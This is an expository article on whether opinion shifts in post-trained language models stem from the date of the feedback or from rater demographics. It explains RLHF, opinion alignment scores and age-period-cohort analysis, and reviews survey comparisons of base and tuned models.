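# Feedback Date versus Rater Demographics as Causes of Opinion Shifts in Tuned Language Models

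## Post-training, and how a model's opinions are compared with surveys

A chatbot starts out as a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. All the later training that turns it into an assistant is called post-training, and the result is a tuned model. Researchers who put opinion-poll questions to both kinds of model have often found that the tuned model's answers are closer to recent survey results, and to the views of liberal and educated people, than those of the base model it came from.

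One explanation for a shift in a model's opinions after post-training is the date of the feedback. Feedback consists of judgments about which answers are good, and developers collect it later than most of the text that the base model learned from. If public opinion moved in the meantime, the feedback would reflect the newer opinions. The other explanation is the people who give the feedback. They form a rater pool, often a fairly small group of paid workers, and follow rater guidelines, which are written instructions on what counts as a good answer. If the pool or the guidelines lean liberal, the model may come to lean the same way. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because a group whose views run ahead of the public's in one year can look just like the public of a later year. The difference matters a lot in practice, because a new round of ratings will update opinions that have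 become outdated, but a new round from the same pool will reproduce a lean that came from the raters.

### From base model to tuned model

The base model learns by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. No raters take part, but human judgment still enters through the people who wrote the text and the engineers who chose which of it to keep. The text also has a cutoff date, after which the developers added nothing.

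Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out the classic recipe for post-training in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors and turned GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI, into an assistant called InstructGPT. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Contractors wrote the answers, and the training set held about 13,000 prompts. Each example reflects the judgments of several people. The contractor decided what to write, under guidelines from the researchers, who also settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. Contractors also wrote many of the prompts and OpenAI's customers supplied the others, so both groups influenced which subjects came up.

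Next the contractors compared answers. For each of some 33,000 prompts they ranked between four and nine answers, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a model that scores answers in place of the raters. It gives each answer a number r, and its training sets these numbers so that the gap between two of them matches the odds of a rater preferring one answer to the other:

P(rater prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

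Equal scores mean even odds. A gap of 1 means that a rater would pick the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time.

The last stage is preference optimization, which pushes the model towards answers that raters preferred. The model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty that keeps the model from straying too far from its SFT version. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts here and no new human labels, so the reward model was applying raters' earlier judgments to answers they never saw. A common shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), drops the reward model and trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, as Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) explain in *Value Drifts*, so the date of the feedback is the date of the pairs.

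Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on post-training, describes how developers buy human ratings. They sign a contract with a data company and agree on detailed guidelines, and the company delivers ratings in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks. Developers expect to throw away more of the early batches than of the later ones. The rater pool therefore depends on the workforce the company has available, and the feedback dates from a window of a few weeks. The base model's training text has a different date. According to Microsoft Azure's *Llama 2 7b*, the catalogue page for one of Meta's models, the base model's text stops in September 2022, while some of the tuning data runs to July 2023.

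Much of today's feedback is AI feedback, meaning ratings or example answers produced by a model instead of a person. The earliest documented large-scale case was Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022 and Lambert describes in *Lecture 7* of the course that accompanies the textbook. People write a list of principles, for instance that an answer should not encourage violence. The model drafts an answer, criticises it against one principle, rewrites it, and repeats this with other principles. The final drafts become examples for SFT. Then a model receives two answers along with some of the principles and picks the better one, and these choices replace human rankings. Price was a major reason the practice spread. Lambert puts the price of one human preference at $1 to $10 or more, and of one from a model at under a cent. According to Lambert, model-written examples have largely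 taken over SFT, while preference data still comes from both people and models, and the leading companies still treat their human ratings as a competitive advantage.

The Allen Institute for AI published all the data for its Olmo 3 models, so their post-training is unusually easy to examine. For the SFT stage of the chat version, the developers replaced answers by the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with answers by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). The preference stage used about 260,000 pairs of answers. GPT-4.1 judged 125,000 pairs, a mechanical rule settled another 125,000, and 10,000 were longer conversations (*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, 2026). Under the rule, a large model and a tiny one answer the same prompt, and the large model's answer counts as preferred whatever it contains. In the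 final stage, programs check mathematics and code, and a language model scores general chat.

Human judgment remains here mainly outside the rating step. People wrote many of the prompts, and developers chose the judge and the filters. One filter, for the reasoning version of the model, removed examples whose reasoning reflected Chinese political values, which was an editorial decision about opinions that no rater made. AI feedback also has two dates, the date when the judging model produced its judgment and the earlier date when its own training data ended. Another company trained that model, with its own choice of text, raters and guidelines.

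### Reading an opinion from a model

A model's "opinions" is shorthand for the pattern of its answers. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) use the word with that caveat in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, and their way of measuring the pattern has become standard. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and gave each to the model as text, with the answer options lettered A, B, C and so on in the survey's order.

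A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the method needs no written reply. The researcher takes the probabilities of the option letters and rescales them to sum to 1. Suppose the four letters get 0.08, 0.16, 0.24 and 0.32, and the remaining 0.20 is spread over other tokens. Dividing each letter's probability by 0.80 gives (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4), the model's opinion distribution for that question. If the survey offered "refused" as an option, Santurkar and colleagues leave it out of the calculation and compare refusals separately.

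The other distribution comes from the poll. It is the share of respondents who chose each option, weighted to correct for people the sample under-represents. Researchers can compute it for the whole country or for a single group, and Santurkar and colleagues did so for 60 groups, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over.

Researchers cannot always see all of a model's token probabilities. For OpenAI's models, the experiments in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) had access to only the five most likely tokens. One substitute is to ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers, as in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), where one method collects five separate answers to each question. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, had models write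 a string of thirty letters, each representing one respondent. Researchers can also ask the model for the distribution directly. For example, a model asked how much it trusts vaccines, on a scale from "a lot" to "not at all", might write 0.7, 0.2, 0.05, 0.05.

A model's token probabilities can differ widely from the percentages it writes out. Meister and colleagues told models the exact bias of a coin and had them simulate a flip. The token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the stated bias, while the written-out percentages were much closer. On survey questions, too, token probabilities often concentrate on one or two options far more than human answers do, and *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) uses written-out percentages instead.

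The percentages a model writes out, however, may reflect what it can report about other people's answers rather than what it would answer itself. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) separate the two in *Speak vs. Know*. They tested three models on the World Values Survey, an international poll, and the two measures had the same most likely option on only 56% to 68% of the questions, depending on the model. This could mislead a comparison of dates, because a model whose training text included newer poll reports could write out newer percentages without answering any differently itself. Token probabilities are the better guide to what a user would get, and a researcher can also take them from a base model, which has had no training in following a request for percentages.

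### The opinion alignment score

Santurkar and colleagues then boil the comparison down to a number from 0 to 1, the opinion alignment score. For a question with N ordered options, refusals excluded,

score = 1 − W / (N − 1)

where W is the Wasserstein distance between the model's distribution and the survey's. Think of the options as places numbered 1 to N, with each distribution as a heap of sand at every place. W is the least work that turns one set of heaps into the other, where work is the amount of sand times the number of places it moves. The most work possible is N − 1, when all the sand travels from one end to the other, so the division keeps the score between 0 and 1. For a whole survey, the score is the average over its questions.

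When the options are ordered, you can find W quickly by adding up the gaps between the running totals of the two distributions. Here is the model from above compared with an invented survey result.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Survey | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Model, running total | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Survey, running total | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
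| Gap | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The gaps add up to W = 0.5. With four options, the score is 1 − 0.5/3, or about 0.83. Moving sand gives the same W. The model has 0.2 too much sand on option 4. Of that, 0.1 has to move three places and 0.1 has to move two, which makes 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

Unlike an option-by-option comparison of the shares, the Wasserstein distance takes the order of the options into account. Suppose every respondent answered "a great deal". A model that puts all its probability on "a fair amount" is nearly right, and one that puts it all on "not at all" is as wrong as it could be. An option-by-option comparison would rate them the same, while the Wasserstein distance rates the first as closer. A final option such as "neither" has no natural place at the end of the scale, so Santurkar and colleagues give it the average position of the others.

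The score depends on how spread out the answers are as well as which way they lean, which matters when comparing base and tuned models. Against the same invented survey, a model that gave each of the four options 0.25, and so expressed no view, would score 0.97, while a model that put everything on option 3 would score 0.70. Liu and colleagues found that Mongolia ranked second among 66 countries and regions in how closely it matched the percentages one Olmo model wrote out, and they attribute this to Mongolian answers being nearly uniform. A rising score may therefore mean only that a model's answers have become more evenly spread across the options.

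A single score also gives no information about time or people, so researchers compare the same model with several distributions. Suppose a later wave of the invented survey gave (0.15, 0.25, 0.3, 0.3). The model would score about 0.92 against it, up from 0.83, and would seem to match recent opinion. But if university graduates had given the same answers in the earlier wave, the model would score 0.92 against them too.

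### The candidate causes

Ouyang and colleagues list the base model's training data, the labelers and the researchers' instructions among the things that shape a tuned model. Adding the dates and AI feedback gives five possible causes of a shift in a model's opinions, and several may affect the same model.

- Collection date: people gave the feedback after public opinion had moved on from the bulk of the base model's text.
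- Rater pool: the people who gave the feedback held different views from the public at the time.
- Rater guidelines: the written instructions favoured certain answers, whatever the raters themselves believed.
- Pretraining text: the opinions were already in the text that the base model learned from, and post-training brought them to the surface.
- AI feedback: another model supplied the ratings or example answers, and its own leanings came along with them.

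## Why one set of ratings cannot separate date from raters

A developer who collects one batch of feedback gets one collection date, one rater pool and one set of rater guidelines. Nobody can tell from that batch alone how the ratings would have come out on a different date or with different raters.

### Three effects and one number

Let F(d, r, g) stand for the share of ratings that favour some opinion, say approval of a policy, when raters r judge answers on date d under guidelines g. Each effect is a difference between two feedback sets that are alike in every respect except one:

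- period effect = F(2022, r, g) − F(2014, r, g), where only the date changes
- population effect = F(d, pool, g) − F(d, public, g), where only the people change
- guideline effect = F(d, r, new) − F(d, r, old), where only the instructions change

Each effect takes two values of F to compute, and one feedback set supplies one.

In an invented example, 60% of people under 35 and 40% of older people approve of a policy in 2014. By 2022, approval has risen ten points in both groups, to 70% and 50%. Under-35s make up 30% of the public but 75% of the rater pool. The example assumes for now that the guidelines have no effect and that raters rate as they would answer a survey. Overall approval is then the average of the two groups' rates, weighted by each group's share of the public or the rater pool. For the public in 2014, it is 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 40 = 46%.

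| Approval, % | Public (30% under 35) | Rater pool (75% under 35) |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 46 | 55 |
| 2022 | 56 | 65 |
| 2022, if the young had reached 75% | 57.5 | 68.75 |

Approval differs by one point between the 2014 rater pool and the 2022 public. With two answer options, the opinion alignment score is 1 minus the gap in approval, so a model that reproduced the 2014 pool exactly would score 0.91 against the 2014 survey and 0.99 against the 2022 survey. Anyone comparing those scores would wrongly guess that the eight-year-old feedback was recent.

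The match also doesn't require specially chosen numbers. If a share s of the rater pool is under 35, approval is 40 + 20s percent in 2014 and 50 + 20s percent in 2022. Eight years of change therefore raise approval as much as a 50-percentage-point increase in the share of young raters. A 2014 pool with 80% under 35 would give 56% approval, the same as the 2022 public.

The gap between the public of 2014, at 46%, and the rater pool of 2022, at 65%, is 19 points. Someone with the whole table can split it into 10 points for period (46 to 56) and 9 for population (56 to 65), but a developer who has only the 2022 pool's feedback cannot. Rater guidelines add another possible cause, because 2022 raters who mirrored the public would also produce 65% if their instructions raised the figure by nine points.

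The clean split into 10 and 9 also depends on both age groups having moved by the same amount. If approval among the young had risen to 75%, as in the last row of the table, the total gap would be 22.75 points. Changing the date first and then the people gives 11.5 points for period and 11.25 for population. Changing the people first gives 13.75 for period and 9 for population. Both orders are valid. The results differ by 2.25 points because the young moved five points more than the old, and the pool has 45 percentage points more young people than the public (0.45 × 5 = 2.25). These 2.25 points appear only when both the date and the people change, which statisticians call an interaction. Dividing them equally between the two effects gives 12.625 for period and 10.125 for population, but that is a convention. A statement such as "half of the shift comes from the date" has no definite meaning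 in such a case unless it comes with the order of subtraction.

### Age, date and birth year

A study that filled in all four cells under the same guidelines would solve the problem described so far, because it could measure the effects directly. A harder problem is that a study using "the same mix of raters" at both dates cannot hold both age and birth year fixed. People under 35 in 2014 were born in about 1980 or later, while those under 35 in 2022 were born in about 1988 or later. Matching the raters' ages at both dates therefore changes their birth years, and keeping the same people makes them eight years older in 2022.

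Demographers have struggled with this for decades under the name of age-period-cohort analysis. "Period" here is the date of the survey, and a birth cohort is the people born in the same span of years. Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, review the many attempts to divide a trend among three kinds of cause: people change as they get older, events affect everybody at once, and new cohorts take the place of old ones. The obstacle is one line of arithmetic:

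age = period − birth year

Whoever knows two of these knows the third. Suppose approval follows straight lines,

approval = constant + α × age + π × year + γ × birth year

where α, π and γ are the points gained per year of age, per calendar year and per later year of birth. Since age − year + birth year is always zero, anyone may multiply it by any number ν and add it to the right-hand side without altering a single prediction. The slopes then become α + ν, π − ν and γ + ν. Every choice of ν fits the data exactly as well as every other.

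If the younger group in the invented figures is 25 on average and the older group 50, the 20-point gap between them is 0.8 points per year of age. The ten-point rise over eight years is 1.25 points per calendar year. Three different accounts fit these figures, each with a different slope set to zero.

| Assumption | Per year of age (α) | Per calendar year (π) | Per later birth year (γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
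| Birth year has no effect | −0.8 | +1.25 | 0 |
| Ageing has no effect | 0 | +0.45 | +0.8 |
| Calendar year has no effect | +0.45 | 0 | +1.25 |

In the top row, people become less approving with age while the country as a whole quickly becomes more approving. In the bottom row, events have no effect, people become more approving with age, and each cohort starts out more approving than the last. Both rows predict the same approval for every person in every year.

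Neither a more sophisticated regression nor a different kind of survey can separate the effects. A single survey compares old and young on one date, so it gives only α − γ, here −0.8. Following one cohort over time gives only α + π, here 0.45. Fosse and Winship add that the predicted values are the same for every ν, so researchers cannot use fit to choose the right account.

This affects feedback because there are two ways to keep the raters "the same". If the 2014 raters came back in 2022, their approval would have risen by 0.45 × 8 = 3.6 points. A new pool with the ages those raters had in 2014 would show a rise of 1.25 × 8 = 10 points. The period effect here holds the mix of raters fixed, so it is the 10-point rise. Demographers use the term more narrowly, for π alone.

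### Hidden assumptions, and bounds

Since the data allow infinitely many answers, a study that reports a single one must have added an assumption. According to Fosse and Winship, the most common method is to leave out one of the three variables, which sets its effect to zero. Other studies set the effects of two neighbouring groups equal, as one study of tuberculosis did for ages 5–9 and 10–14. Even this seemingly harmless assumption determines all three slopes, and a small error in it can make the estimates very inaccurate.

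Multilevel models, which treat survey years and birth cohorts as overlapping groups of respondents, also make a hidden assumption. Fosse and Winship fitted the usual version to US data on party independence, trust and vocabulary, and each time it gave a birth-year effect with no overall slope. They attribute this to the way the model handles its groups, which pushes the cohort slope towards zero because there are usually more cohorts than survey years. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the effects of generation using age-period-cohort analysis* applies a similar model to marriage, with birth years lumped into four or five generations, and gets a steep trend across generations. The model estimates that 38% of 23-to-38-year-olds in four chosen survey years would be married if all of them were Millennials, and 68% if all belonged to the Silent Generation. Pew warns that the method depends on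 assumptions that may not hold. Fosse and Winship note that coarser or finer grouping changes the results, so some of that steepness could come from the grouping.

US attitudes to homosexuality are among the opinions that moved most in recent decades, and they are the clearest example of the problem. Some researchers, including Pampel (2016), concluded that generational replacement was crucial to the change, while others, including Twenge, Sherman and Wells (2016), found that it hardly mattered. Ekstam (2021), in *The Liberalization of American Attitudes to Homosexuality*, analysed more than four decades of survey data using two measures of tolerance and traced the disagreement to the studies' identifying assumptions, which differed and were neither stated nor justified. Ekstam recommends stating the assumptions, justifying them with what is known about socialisation and ageing, and claiming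 only what they support.

One way to do that is bounding, which *Bounding Analyses of Age-Period-Cohort Effects* (2019), also by Fosse and Winship, develops. Researchers find the range of values that fits the data under assumptions weak enough to defend, such as the sign of one slope. In the invented example, α + π must equal 0.45 and π + γ must equal 1.25. If ageing never makes people more approving, α is zero or less, so π is at least 0.45. If later cohorts are no less approving than earlier ones, γ is zero or more, so π is at most 1.25. Under both assumptions, events would have moved opinion by between 3.6 and 10 points over eight years.

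That range is wide, but it would narrow to between 3.6 and 5.2 points if other evidence showed that ageing lowers approval by at most 0.2 points a year. A reader who doubts the 0.2 figure can substitute another and see how the range changes, which is much harder with a multilevel model.

Only the straight-line parts of the three effects are undetermined, so the difficulty is with slow drift. Sudden departures from the line can be measured without any extra assumption. If approval jumped at every age in the year of a court ruling and then returned to its usual rate of change, the jump would show up whatever the value of ν.

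### Do people change their minds, or does the public change its members?

Panel surveys, which question the same people repeatedly, can at least show how much individuals' opinions change. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) uses the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of US adults. Between 2006 and 2014, the survey followed three groups of respondents, interviewing each group three times over four years. The paper compares how well the first and second answers predict the third. If people change their minds for good, the second answer should be the better predictor. If they have a settled view and their answers only vary around it, the two should predict the third equally well.

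Kiley and Vaisey found no sign of lasting change on 75 of 183 items, about 40%, and very little on most of the others. One item asked whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it in all three interviews, 257 gave a different answer the second time. If all these changes were temporary, about half of those people, or 129, would give the new answer again in the third interview, and 147 did. The surplus of 18 people is less than 1% of the sample, though this item showed more lasting change than three quarters of the items. The surplus was below 5% on every item.

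Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge that the test cannot detect a uniform shift in opinion. If the whole population moves by the same amount in the same direction, people keep their positions relative to one another, and the model's intercept absorbs the movement. A developer collecting newer feedback would hope to capture exactly this kind of shift. *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021), a second study, also models the average. They treated each item in each panel as a separate test, 536 in all. Settled views explained the data better in 71% of the tests and lasting change in 16%, with the rest undecided. A stricter model, in which even the average never moved, fitted 83% acceptably. Most questions therefore had little common movement to miss, at least over four years.

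The main reply was that four years is a short time. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (Lersch 2023) used long-running panels and let each person's views follow their own straight line over time. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, by Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, reports that the data favoured this model over one with fixed views for 297 of Lersch's 428 items. But the average change was only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years.

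Edelmann and colleagues argue that the two camps needed to estimate a quantity rather than answer a yes-or-no question. Using 609 items from seven panels in five countries, they excluded random fluctuation and estimated how much of the remaining variation in answers came from people changing during the panel rather than from lasting differences between people. The median was 9.4%, and the highest figure for any item was 26%. I don't think this proves either camp right, but individual change was the smaller part on every item they tested.

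Some raters would change their answers more than others if a developer asked them again. Where Kiley and Vaisey found a difference by age, mostly young people made lasting changes, and on general trust and political ideology they found no sign of such change after age 30. Edelmann and colleagues compared Americans with and without a college degree on the same 183 items. On more than 80% of them, personal change made up a smaller share of the variation among graduates than among people without a degree. A pool of young graduates therefore combines a trait associated with more change and one associated with less.

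Gay rights was an exception to the general pattern. All six items on the subject showed lasting change, which Kiley and Vaisey connect to its prominence and to the politicians who changed sides in those years. Ekstam analyzed the same panels in *Change and Continuity in Attitudes Toward Homosexuality Across the Lifespan*. Answers on same-sex marriage correlated at 0.70 across four years, compared with 0.59 for how liberal or conservative people called themselves, yet average support rose by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ekstam also found that answers grew more stable with age, and reads this as support for generational replacement, while granting that it does not settle the dispute and that differences between cohorts could look like differences between ages. But the rise in support happened among the same respondents, so apart from any effect of dropouts, replacement cannot explain it.

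In *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021) tracked the share of Americans who see nothing wrong in same-sex relations, which rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018. They regressed the answers on survey year and birth year, then multiplied the survey-year slope by the number of years elapsed and the birth-year slope by the change in average birth year.

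| Percentage points | Change within cohorts | Cohort replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | −4.6 | +4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | +9.6 | +4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | +21.0 | +8.2 |
| 1973–2018 | +27.2 | +17.4 |

Cohort replacement continued throughout, while change within cohorts reversed direction and then became the larger source of change. Kranjac and Wagmiller warn that their method does not solve the age-period-cohort problem, because any ageing effect affects both columns. In the notation above, their survey-year slope is α + π and their birth-year slope is γ − α. The right-hand column therefore measures the effect of birth year alone only if ageing has no effect.

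Support for legalising marijuana also rose a lot in recent years, but the panels show only weak lasting change in individuals, and Kiley and Vaisey attribute the trend mainly to cohort replacement.

### When "more recent" partly means "younger"

Suppose opinion on some question depends only on birth year. Nobody changes their mind, and public opinion shifts only because older people die and younger ones reach adulthood. If the public's age structure stays the same, its average birth year advances by one year every year. A rater pool that is eight years younger than the public then gives, today, the answers that the public will give in eight years. In this case, saying that the feedback matches recent opinion is the same as saying that the raters were young. A developer who went back to the same raters eight years later would get the same ratings.

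At the other extreme, birth year has no effect on opinion and everyone's views change together. Young raters' views are then no closer to later public opinion than older raters' views, so a match with later surveys has to come from the date, the guidelines or some rater trait other than age. Opinion change on marijuana seems to be closer to the replacement extreme. Change on same-sex relations since 2002 is closer to the shared-change extreme, but younger cohorts were still more approving, so a young pool of raters would have been ahead of the public.

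### What one can still find out

If a developer has recorded the raters' ages, it can estimate from a single feedback set how much their youth contributed to the shift. In the invented 2022 pool, 70% of the young and 50% of the old approve. Reweighting them to the public's proportions lowers approval from 65% to 56%, so age accounts for 9 points. This works only if raters answer like other people of their age, and paid raters may well differ in ways that nobody recorded. The remaining 10 points above the 2014 survey could come from the date, the guidelines or those unrecorded differences. If a 2022 survey of the public also showed 56%, that would suggest the date was the cause.

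*Dissecting the Lexis Table* (Fosse, 2023) shows that researchers with ratings from two or more dates can estimate two sums of slopes with no added assumption. The first, γ + π, is the change from year to year among people of a given age. The second, α + π, is the change within a cohort as it gets older. In the invented example, they are 1.25 and 0.45 points a year.

The useful quantities for a developer are γ + π, the shift to expect from recruiting a fresh pool of the same ages, and α + π, the shift to expect from asking the old raters again. The developer can choose between new and old raters without knowing how much of either shift comes from ageing, events or birth year, provided the guidelines stayed the same. If the developer revised them between the two dates, the effect of the revision would enter both sums and look just like faster change in public opinion.

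## Comparisons of released models with dated and demographic surveys

Outsiders can rarely see the feedback used to tune a company's models, but they can ask a released model survey questions and check whose answers it matches most closely. Researchers have compared models' answers with those of demographic groups, which bears on the rater pool, and with surveys from different years, which bears on the feedback date. They have also asked base models and their tuned versions the same questions.

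### Nine models and sixty groups

Santurkar and colleagues gave their 1,498 Pew questions to nine models, six from OpenAI and three from AI21 Labs. Each of the 60 demographic groups resembled the US public more than any of the models did. The base models' opinions were closest to those of moderates and people on low incomes, while those of OpenAI's later tuned models were closest to those of liberals and well-off, well-educated people. The table compares opinion alignment scores for davinci, a base model, and text-davinci-003, the most recent tuned model in the study.

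| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| $30,000–$50,000 | 0.790 | 0.698 | −0.092 |
| $50,000–$75,000 | 0.784 | 0.702 | −0.082 |
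| $75,000–$100,000 | 0.781 | 0.705 | −0.076 |
| $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

The tuned model's score with liberals fell from 0.774 to 0.721, so it did not move towards them. Its score fell for every other group too, but it fell more for conservatives and poorer people, which changed the order of the groups. Very liberal respondents went from last place among the five ideological groups to second, and the income ranking reversed completely.

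Some of the change between the two columns may also come from pretraining rather than post-training, because OpenAI did not make text-davinci-003 from davinci. It is an improved version of text-davinci-002, which started from a different model, code-davinci-002.

The next table lists the differences between groups' scores, which show more clearly how the lean built up. A positive number means the model is closer to the first group named.

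| Model | Liberal minus conservative | $100,000+ minus under $30,000 | Ages 18–29 minus 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (base) | +0.001 | −0.024 | +0.025 |
| text-davinci-001 | +0.008 | −0.006 | +0.007 |
| text-davinci-002 | +0.019 | +0.006 | +0.012 |
| text-davinci-003 | +0.038 | +0.016 | +0.002 |
| j1-grande (AI21, base) | −0.014 | −0.031 | +0.024 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta (AI21, tuned) | +0.008 | −0.023 | +0.029 |

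The gap in favour of liberals doubled between text-davinci-002, which OpenAI tuned by SFT, and text-davinci-003, which added reinforcement learning, a form of preference optimization. Santurkar and colleagues describe AI21's tuned model as similar to the base models, and it did end up close to them, still matching moderates and people on low incomes best. But its liberal-conservative gap moved by 0.022, more than half the 0.037 difference between davinci and text-davinci-003, while its income and age gaps hardly moved.

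Rater demographics are one possible explanation for the OpenAI pattern. Santurkar and colleagues point out that the groups closest to OpenAI's tuned models resemble the mostly young, college-educated contractors who answered a survey for the InstructGPT paper. In a footnote they decline to go further, because OpenAI has not disclosed the data or the raters behind its commercial models. The results by age are another reason for caution. If young raters had passed on the views typical of their age group, the tuned models should be closer to the young than davinci was. Instead, the gap between the youngest and oldest groups shrank from 0.025 to 0.002. Santurkar and colleagues link the poor match with people over 65 to the near absence of older raters, but that poor match already existed in davinci, which had no raters.

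The age column doesn't support the date explanation much either. Where opinion changes because younger cohorts replace older ones, feedback that brings a model up to date should also move it closer to young people's opinions. The Pew polls ran from April 2017 to July 2021, but each covered a different topic, so they can't be used to test the date explanation directly by tracking answers to the same question over time.

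### Near-certain answers

Every group's score fell because text-davinci-003 gave more than 99% of its probability to a single option on most questions. Its approval of Joe Biden, for example, was above 99%. People disagree even within groups, so a model like this scores lower against all of them.

Loss of diversity can also change which group a model matches best. Suppose 70% of liberals and 40% of conservatives approve of a president, and a base model puts 52% on "approve". With two options, the score is 1 minus the gap between the model's share and the group's, so the model scores 0.82 with liberals and 0.88 with conservatives. If post-training then pushes the 52% to 100%, the model favours the same answer as before but scores 0.70 with liberals and 0.40 with conservatives. Both scores drop and liberals now rank first, although nobody's feedback favoured a liberal answer over a conservative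 one. If the base model's slight preferences lean liberal on most questions, sharpening alone could produce a pattern like that in the first table.

Santurkar and colleagues concentrated each group's distribution of answers almost entirely on its most common answer, then compared the models with these "modal" opinions on contentious topics. The answers of text-davinci-003 had converged on the modal views of liberals and moderates, a result they describe as close to a caricature of those groups. Liberal-leaning feedback could explain this, but so could tuning that sharpened a faint liberal lean already in the base model. Checking whether the tuned model's most likely answers differ from the base model's would distinguish the two explanations, since sharpening alone would leave those answers unchanged.

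### Base models and their tuned versions

In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared released models with respondents to the 2022 and 2024 rounds of the Cooperative Election Study, a US survey with 60,000 respondents in each round. They used policy questions from both rounds, including 46 from 2022. For each round, they computed the single dimension along which respondents' answers varied most, with Democrats at the negative end and Republicans at the positive end, and placed the models on it.

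Aldahoul and colleagues compared a base model with its tuned version in three families, Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 70B and Falcon 3. They asked each version every question ten times, five times with "Support" listed first and five with "Oppose" first, and kept the most frequent answer. The base models mostly scored within about a point of people who identify with neither party. The tuned versions scored near strong Democrats, who averaged −3.06 in 2022. From base to tuned version, Qwen moved left by 3.4 points in 2022 and 3.0 in 2024, Falcon by 2.9 and 2.4, and Llama by 1.0 and 1.6.

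The method keeps only the favourite answer, so sharpening cannot explain these shifts. Post-training must have changed which option the models favoured on many questions. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that post-training either introduced the partisan lean or greatly amplified it. Llama fits "amplified" better, because its base version already scored −1.73 in 2022, between weak and strong Democrats and well over half of the way from zero to the tuned score.

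How much the result means depends on whether base models near the centre give moderate answers or erratic ones. Aldahoul and colleagues dropped a fourth family, Mistral Nemo, because its base version chose whichever of "Support" and "Oppose" came first on every question. The other three base models passed this check, favouring the same answer under both orders more than 85% of the time. But a model inclined to say "Support" to any proposal, liberal or conservative, would also pass and land near the centre. The paper reports that the base models gave a near-even mix of liberal and conservative answers, at least as inconsistent as the median voter's, while the tuned versions were about as consistent as strong partisans. So tuning reduced the diversity of answers across questions as well as within each one.

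Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, took more care over how they asked. They collected 89 political statements, some from the World Values Survey and some from the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz. Each statement came in three versions, the original, a paraphrase and a reversal that expressed the opposite political view. Ten different introductions, from "give your opinion" to no introduction at all, made 30 prompts per statement. With eleven models and three runs this gave 88,110 responses, nearly all in free text, which a trained classifier labelled as agreeing, disagreeing or neutral. The measure of lean is

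lean = ½ × [(agree − disagree on right-wing statements) − (agree − disagree on left-wing statements)]

where "agree" and "disagree" are shares of the answers. It runs from −1, for a model that always takes the left-wing side, to +1. A model that agrees with everything scores zero.

The base models scored around zero, and the tuned versions of Falcon, Llama and Mistral all leaned left, though even the most biased model was only about halfway to the extreme. GPT-4 was close to the centre. The base models' scores changed with the prompt, however. One Llama base model was strongly right-wing when the prompt began "Please respond" and moderately left-wing when it asked for an opinion. Faulborn and colleagues acknowledge that prompts may not suit base models, which are not trained to answer questions. Scores also depended on the choice of questions. GPT-3.5 looked more biased on the Political Compass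 than on the World Values Survey. It agreed with a Political Compass statement that people who refuse work should not expect society's support, and also with a World Values Survey statement that government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone.

### Partisan structure inside the base model

Strong opinions in both directions can average out to a centrist position. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) looked for such opinions inside Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller relative of the Llama model above. Tam first used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the tuned model's internal activations that separated Republican from Democratic text. Tam then gave the base and tuned versions 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Medicare for All would", and measured where each fell along that direction.

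The base model's scores ranged from −0.5 to 1.253, and the tuned model's from −0.011 to 0.388, a range less than a quarter as wide. The text also became more neutral. The base model generated text calling Medicare for All a disaster for the American people and abortion access "a right, not a privilege". The tuned model generated a neutral description of Medicare for All and listed the arguments on each side of abortion access.

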